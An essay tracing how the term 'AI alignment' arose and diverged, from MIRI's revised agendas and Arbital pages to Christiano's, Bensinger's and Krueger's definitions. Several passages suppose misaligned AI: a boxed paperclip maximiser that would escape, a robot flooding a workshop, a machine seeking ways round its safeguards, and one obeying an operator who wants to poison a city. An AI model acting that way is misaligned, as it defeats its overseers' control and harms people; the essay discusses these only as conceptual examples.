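MIRI had two agendas on alignment and needed to tell them apart, so it retitled the older one *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. MIRI's *Revisions*, a list of its substantially edited papers, includes three versions of that agenda. The first is dated 23 December 2014. In the second, dated 25 June 2015, MIRI rewrote the first and last sections for a Springer anthology. The third, dated 15 July 2016, has the new title.

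The renamed version keeps the definition of "aligned" almost word for word but changes some of the surrounding text. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) added a footnote saying that "aligned with the interests of sentient beings" might be more careful wording, since they would not want to benefit humans at the expense of animals or sentient machines. They changed the positive impact they hoped for from "on humanity" to "on the world", and retitled the section "The Value Learning Problem" as "Value Specification". They also rewrote a sentence that used "aligned" in the narrow sense. It had said that reliable, error-tolerant designs are beneficial only if they are also aligned with human interests, and it now requires the resulting agent to pursue "desirable outcomes".

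These changes can mislead anyone who uses the agenda as evidence of what MIRI thought in 2014. The renamed file still has its old report number, 2014–8, and later authors, including Taylor and colleagues, cite it with the old year and the new title. Taylor and colleagues also credit the 2014 agenda with the term "value specification", although the original heading was "The Value Learning Problem". The footnote about sentient beings may date from 2015 or 2016, so it isn't evidence of MIRI's views in 2014 either.

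### How Arbital's main page changed

Yudkowsky created Arbital's main page on the subject on 26 March 2015 and last updated it on 27 January 2017. The page's earliest recorded text calls the subject "value alignment theory" or "AI alignment theory" and defines it as the study of how to develop a highly advanced AI "such that running this AI produces good real-world outcomes". It also lists two older terms, "robust and beneficial Superintelligence" and "Friendly AI theory".

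In a later edit, Yudkowsky replaced the opening names with "the alignment problem for advanced agents" and "AI alignment". He narrowed "value alignment problem", a phrase he credited to Russell, to mean the main subproblem of aligning an AI's preferences with possibly idealised human preferences. Further edits added a warning that "advanced agent" and "good" stand for complicated ideas still under debate, and an explanation of "alignment" as pointing an AI in a direction, as one points a rocket.

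The order of these edits is fairly clear, but their dates are not. Yudkowsky may have revised the page around July 2016, when MIRI dropped "value" from the title of its second agenda, but he could equally have done it months earlier.

The definition of the field hardly changed from the earliest text to the last. The subject was how to build advanced AI that has good results when people run it. On Arbital, "value alignment theory" had been a broad name for this whole field. Arbital's *List* of "value-alignment subjects" includes tripwires, boxes for confining an AI, bargaining between superintelligences, and the worry that ethics research drowns out technical research and makes the field look nontechnical. Yudkowsky narrowed the meaning of "value alignment" and made "AI alignment" the name for the whole field.

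Arbital still uses the old name in the titles of some pages under the main page, such as "Researchers in value alignment theory" and "Glossary (Value Alignment Theory)". Another page's title shortens the name to "VAT".

### "Value" as a placeholder

The glossary exists partly because "value" looks like ordinary English but has a special meaning in the field. *Value alignment glossary* asks writers to create a page for any such word. On Arbital, "value" stands for whatever the speaker ultimately wants from the future of intelligent life, much as x stands for an unknown number. One researcher might fill it in with human flourishing and another with coherent extrapolated volition, but they can still work together on getting an AI to pursue the chosen goal and keep pursuing it while it rewrites itself. The placeholder doesn't suit someone who believes that any sufficiently intelligent mind will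 discover what is right and do it, because that person would see no problem to solve.

Arbital's *Linguistic conventions in value alignment* separates five things that people might otherwise all call "what the AI is for". Yudkowsky's old example of an AI that is supposed to make humans smile shows how they can come apart:

| What the word refers to | In the example | Term |
|---|---|---|
| What the programmers said they wanted | "Make people smile" | desire |
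| What they meant | Happy people | intended goal |
| What they should want | Still under debate | value |
| The goal represented inside the AI | A high count of smiles | preference, or utility |
| What the AI tends to bring about | Tiny smiley faces everywhere | optimization target |

Some of these terms cover more than one row. "Desire" can also mean what the programmers meant, for example, and "preference" can also apply to humans. But "value" never refers to the goal inside the AI. A paperclip maximiser assigns higher utility to an outcome with more paperclips, but this does not make the outcome valuable. This supports Bensinger's second reason for avoiding "value alignment". Under Arbital's rules the phrase means aligning the AI's preferences with value, but an ordinary reader would probably think of two sets of values.

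Arbital's *Value achievement dilemma* arranges the main problems from the largest to the smallest, so that each contains the next:

- The value achievement dilemma is how life that began on Earth can achieve an acceptable share of its potential value.
- The AI alignment problem is how to create AIs such that running them produces outcomes of acceptably high value.
- The value alignment problem is how to create AIs that want to bring about events of high value.
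- The value identification problem, or value learning problem, is how to pinpoint high-value outcomes in the AI's decision-making.

The largest problem might be solvable without AI, for example by making humans more intelligent. It also excludes some ideas that are safe but useless. Suppose engineers seal a superintelligence inside three layers of simulation and let out a single bit, which shows whether it has proved a given theorem. This may be secure, but nobody has a plan for saving the world that needs only proved theorems.

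AI alignment is broader than value alignment because it includes measures for when the AI's values are wrong, such as corrigibility and boxing. Bostrom counted boxing as capability control, so Arbital's "AI alignment" is about as broad as his "control problem", whereas "value alignment" is closer to his "motivation selection". Value identification is narrower still, because an AI might know what people value without being motivated to act on it, just as people can understand natural selection and still use contraceptives.

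Arbital separates AI alignment from the choice of what to value. It calls that choice the "value selection problem" and treats both as parts of the value achievement dilemma. "Friendly AI" had included the choice, and Yudkowsky's answer was coherent extrapolated volition. Arbital treats his answer as one possible meaning of "value", and people who reject it can still work on AI alignment.

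## Why did "alignment" catch on, and did people mean the same thing by it?

The fullest case for "alignment" from the period is on the main page of Arbital, where Yudkowsky gave three reasons for preferring the word. It suggests pointing an AI in a direction, as engineers have to point a rocket once they have built it. "Control problem" can sound adversarial, as though the rocket were already heading the wrong way and somebody had to wrestle with it. "AI safety" makes good results sound like an optional extra, whereas nobody has a separate theory of "bridge safety" for building bridges that stay up.

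Yudkowsky may have thought of these reasons after MIRI chose the word, since he added at least the one about the rocket in a later, undated edit. Years afterwards, Bensinger recalled that MIRI wanted a more neutral word because "Friendly" made a large technical problem sound as if it were only about giving a machine good values. His explanation has at least some support from the time, since the reader who called the old terms silly in December 2014 had a similar complaint.

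### Are the reasons good ones?

The rocket comparison makes it easy to see that a more powerful engine does not improve a rocket's aim. In *The AI Alignment Problem*, a talk at Stanford University, Yudkowsky (2016) asked what goals people should point advanced machines at and, like Russell, argued that intelligence would not settle the question. The comparison suggests a narrower subject than Arbital's definition of the field, which covers much more than aim, including the debate about how quickly an AI might gain new abilities. Christiano later cited the language of pointing as evidence for his own narrower meaning.

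The objection to "control" reflects a view about design. In the Stanford talk, Yudkowsky said that if a machine is looking for ways round its safeguards in normal operation, something has already gone wrong, even if it would find none. A word that implies a contest might lead engineers to plan for one. But Bostrom's "control problem" always included shaping a machine's goals, and people speak of controlling a thermostat without imagining a struggle. Russell disliked the term in 2014, according to Bensinger, but he put "the problem of control" in the subtitle of his 2019 book.

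The bridge argument is the weakest. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes an existing community that studies the safety of systems acting in the physical world and has formally verified the entire US federal aircraft collision avoidance system. Safety can evidently be its own speciality. Yudkowsky could reply that these specialists are still part of ordinary engineering, which is how he wanted AI researchers to treat the problem. But "alignment" doesn't convey this any better than "safety" does, and the rocket comparison undermines it, because in it engineers build the rocket first and point it afterwards, the two-stage division that Yudkowsky rejected. Russell's 2014 comparison with nuclear fusion had already made Yudkowsky's point more clearly.

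### The case for "safety" and "friendliness"

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared in June 2016, seven weeks after the Stanford talk and five weeks before MIRI announced its second agenda. Its authors, who included Christiano, worked at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They studied "accidents", meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design, and used an office-cleaning robot to show how the causes differ. A robot that knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way has the wrong objective. A robot may throw away someone's phone because its designers, though they know what they want, cannot check every decision. A robot that tries out a wet mop on an electrical outlet may have the right objective but too little experience.

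Russell's "value alignment" is a good description of the problem when a cleaning robot knocks over a vase, but a poor one when the robot puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet. "Safety" covers both cases, and it also suited the audience. Amodei and colleagues thought that extreme scenarios about superintelligence could make the discussion needlessly speculative, and Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, wanted to ground concerns in real machine learning research.

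The two names covered overlapping work. Taylor and colleagues retold a story about a neural network that was supposed to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones. It learned to judge brightness instead, because its training pictures showed the Soviet tanks in sunshine and the American tanks under cloud. Taylor and colleagues wanted systems that would notice such an ambiguity and ask about it. Amodei and colleagues treated much the same problem under a different heading. Taylor and colleagues acknowledged that the underlying challenge was the same, and used "AI safety" for the wider subject.

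The forum post *Don't call it AI alignment* recommends "AI safety" as the general term because it includes both restraining a machine and giving it the right aims. Someone who designs a secure box for a machine, for example, is working on safety but not on alignment. An economist who teaches the subject at Smith College also finds that newcomers understand "AI safety" much more easily. The term's drawback is that it also covers ordinary accidents, such as a self-driving car braking too late. David Krueger, an AI researcher who has long worked on the risk of human extinction, thinks that people in the field adopted "AI safety" around 2015 partly because including such accidents made their subject look more respectable.

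"Friendliness" still has defenders. One reader of Krueger's essays argued that an ant would have no use for a vastly superior being that is "aligned" with its goals, but would like one that is friendly to ants. The argument has some force, because "aligned" doesn't specify whose side the machine is on, while "friendly" at least suggests goodwill towards the weak. However, the reader uses "friendly" to describe a disposition, whereas Yudkowsky meant behaviour, so the word can still mislead even a sympathetic reader.

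### How the word spread

Yudkowsky presented "the AI alignment problem" to an audience outside MIRI in a talk at Stanford on 5 May 2016. He illustrated it with a robot that has to fill a cauldron, and whose utility is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. The robot floods the workshop because its utility function covers only the cauldron. It also never stops pouring, for the same reason that a machine asked for a million paperclips keeps recounting them. He said that anyone who asks how to correct the function so that it does not break again later is doing AI alignment theory. At one point he still spoke of building "a friendly AI". In October, he presented *Fundamental Difficulties in Aligning Advanced AI* (Yudkowsky, 2016) at a conference on the ethics of AI at New York University. Soares (2017) based a talk at Google on the Stanford one and introduced alignment research as a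 "subfield" of AI.

The talks show who was using the word, but not whether anyone in the audience adopted it. Christiano's case is much better documented. He had been writing a blog called "AI Control", and by "control" he meant getting an AI to try to do what people want. He used "alignment" for a different problem, building machines that share human values. The title of his 19 November 2016 post, *AI "safety" vs "control" vs "alignment"* (Christiano 2016), still treats the three terms as distinct.

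In 2017 Bensinger objected to the term "control" in an email discussion that included many people from MIRI. As Christiano remembers it, Bensinger suggested "AI alignment" for what Bostrom had called the second principal-agent problem, the one between developers and their AI. Christiano agreed and renamed his blog "AI Alignment". In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), Christiano defined an aligned AI as one that is trying to do what its operator wants, which was the idea he used to call "control". He later said that he had probably misunderstood Bensinger, and that the main difference between their meanings was that his left out measures such as boxing.

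Others soon used the word in naming their projects. Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, began the *Alignment Newsletter* in April 2018, and the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, took its name that July. Brian Christian's popular book *The Alignment Problem* followed in October 2020. Krueger wrote in a 2021 doctoral thesis that "AI alignment" had recently overtaken "AI safety" as the name for technical work on extinction risk. In 2025 the AAAI announced a special track on AI alignment for its 2026 conference. The call for papers, which Language Log's *Alignment* reproduces, covers security, governance and public participation as well as superintelligence.

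The researcher davidad concludes that practically every current use of "AI alignment" descends at least partly from MIRI's. The order of events fits, but only Christiano has described being persuaded to change terms. He says people had expressed concern about "the control problem", but doesn't say whether they thought it sounded adversarial. Nobody seems to have reported changing terms because of rockets or bridges.

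Other explanations for the word's success have little to do with MIRI's arguments. Language Log counted academic texts containing "alignment" and compared them with those containing "results", to allow for the growing number of texts. For every 100 texts with "results", there were about 10 with "alignment" in the early 1970s and 160 in 2010 to 2014, so academics of all kinds were already using the word more. The figure then fell to 54 in 2020 to 2024, so a general fashion is a poor explanation for the later growth within AI. Krueger says, more practically, that many more researchers began to use the term when companies needed alignment techniques to turn language models such as OpenAI's GPT-3 into products. GPT-3 could translate a list of fruit if someone cleverly set out the first few examples, but it did not reliably follow a plain instruction.

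### Five definitions and three cases

The definitions differ most clearly in awkward cases. Suppose one machine wants only paperclips, but its developers keep it in a box where it can do no harm. A second sincerely tries to please its user and buys apples, although the user prefers oranges. A third does exactly what its operator wants, and the operator wants to poison a city. The table shows whether each machine counts as aligned under each definition. Christiano judged the first two cases himself, and the other verdicts are inferences from the wording of the definitions.

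| Definition of alignment | Bad goals, safely confined | Willing but mistaken | Obeys a malicious operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell, 2014: the machine's objective matches humanity's values | No | Unclear | No |
| MIRI, 2014: the machine reliably pursues beneficial goals | No | Unclear | No |
| MIRI, 2016: its behaviour is in its operators' interests | Unclear | No | Yes |
| Arbital: running it has good outcomes | Yes, if it is also useful | Depends on the damage | Depends on what counts as good |
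| Christiano, 2018: it is trying to do what its operator wants | No | Yes | Yes |

People who judge an AI by its motives and people who judge it by results disagree about whether a confined machine can be aligned. MIRI's 2016 wording is about behaviour, and a machine in a secure box behaves acceptably. But Taylor and colleagues also rejected long-term solutions that depend on a machine failing to think of some strategy, such as a way out of the box. Arbital's definition more readily allows a boxed machine to count as aligned, provided that it does something worthwhile. One forum commenter found it odd to call an AI aligned when it desperately wanted to murder everyone and just could not get away with it. Bensinger answered that two countries can be aligned without caring about each other, and that engineers align parts that have no goals.

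In Christiano's example, a machine fetches apples because it wrongly believes the user wants them. Christiano counts the machine as aligned because it is trying to do "whatever the user wants". Better knowledge would make it a better assistant but not a more aligned one. Russell's wording leaves the case unclear because it does not specify whether the machine's objective is to do what the user wants or to fetch apples. In the cooperative game of 2016, the robot's objective is the human's reward even while its estimate of that reward is wrong, which would make the shopper aligned. If its objective is to fetch apples, it is misaligned. The 2014 definition from Soares and Fallenstein is also unclear here, because it uses the word "reliably" without saying how many honest mistakes a reliable machine may make.

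Whether the malicious operator's machine is aligned depends on whose wishes count. Russell's 2014 wording refers to the whole human race, which rules out the poisoner's machine, but his 2016 game has only one human, and a machine built for that game would serve a poisoner. On Arbital, "good" stands for whatever the speaker ultimately wants, so the poisoner could mean something different by it than everyone else does. Christiano's definition looks the clearest, but his wording has varied. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), he described alignment as an AI trying to do what "you" want, and then what "we" want, and gave an AI that works against humanity as a typical failure. The poisoner's machine does what its operator wants and also works against humanity.

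Christiano admits that his definition is "extremely imprecise" in another way. It relies on what a machine is trying to do, and nobody has a settled method of finding that out. Developers cannot tell from the objective they trained it on, because a machine can end up with other motives, as humans did under natural selection.

### Which meaning came first?

Wei Dai, a long-standing participant in the forum discussions, thinks "AI alignment" should keep Arbital's broad meaning because that meaning came first. Dai blames Christiano for much of the confusion but thinks it was probably unintentional. As evidence, Dai cites the Arbital page and *AI alignment topics*, a document in which Christiano offered to fund research. *AI alignment topics* described alignment as building systems that "robustly advance human interests", which is much broader than having the right intentions.

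Christiano replied that Arbital's definition was so broad that he had never taken it seriously. If alignment is whatever leads to good outcomes, it includes any helpful work on AI ethics and any work that makes a machine more capable, as long as the extra ability does some good. Teaching an AI enough about politics that it does not start a war by accident would be alignment research. Nearly everyone in AI believes that their work has good results, so nearly everyone could claim to work on alignment. Dai suggested counting only problems that AI makes much worse or that the design of an AI could help to solve. That would exclude some work, but probably not teaching an AI about politics.

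Dai had a more substantial worry than precedence, which was that Christiano's definition would lead researchers to neglect some problems. A machine that wants to help might still damage people's values, for example by inventing irresistible entertainments or making persuasive but mistaken moral arguments. Under Christiano's definition, these are failures of competence, not alignment. Christiano conceded that he should not have defended his definition by calling the excluded problems less urgent, but he still wanted a separate word for the problem of motives, even if that word was not "alignment".

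Dai is right about the date of Arbital's broad definition. It goes back to March 2015, two years before Christiano changed his terminology, and Christiano accepted that he had misread the page's date. But Arbital's definition was not the original meaning of "aligned" either, because Russell's comment and MIRI's first agenda are both older. Christiano considers the definition in that agenda basically the same as his own. The two definitions give the same result for the machine in the box but different results for the poisoner, because poisoning a city is not a beneficial goal.

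Bensinger prefers a broad definition because he fears that researchers who study only motives will dismiss a useful technique as not being alignment. But he has given up on getting everyone to agree, and recommends saying "intent alignment" or "outcome alignment" where the difference matters. Christiano did specify "intent alignment" in the 2021 interview.

### Does the confusion do any harm?

In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, Krueger (2026) argues that using "alignment" in several senses makes AI seem safer than it is. A company may call its model aligned because the model seems well behaved, while listeners assume that someone has checked what its goals actually are. Krueger calls this checking "the assurance problem" and thinks it may be harder than alignment itself. The word also hides differences of degree, since no model is perfectly aligned and nobody knows how close is close enough.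 A researcher who calls a model aligned may mean only that it follows instructions, not that people could safely give it power and let it act on its own judgement. Success with today's models also doesn't show that the same methods will work on a superintelligence.

Krueger's last point is that even a complete technical solution would leave open whose intentions the obedient machine serves. It might serve a company that cares only about profit, or a small group planning a coup. People who equate "solving alignment" with preventing a catastrophe assume that this problem will resolve itself.

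Each of these confusions is easy to fall into, and the table shows that two careful people can disagree about the same machine. But Krueger supports the claim about their overall effect only with argument, not with a study of what listeners understand. The word can also mislead in the opposite direction. Someone who hears that a model is "misaligned" may picture a machine with hostile goals when the model only bought the wrong fruit.
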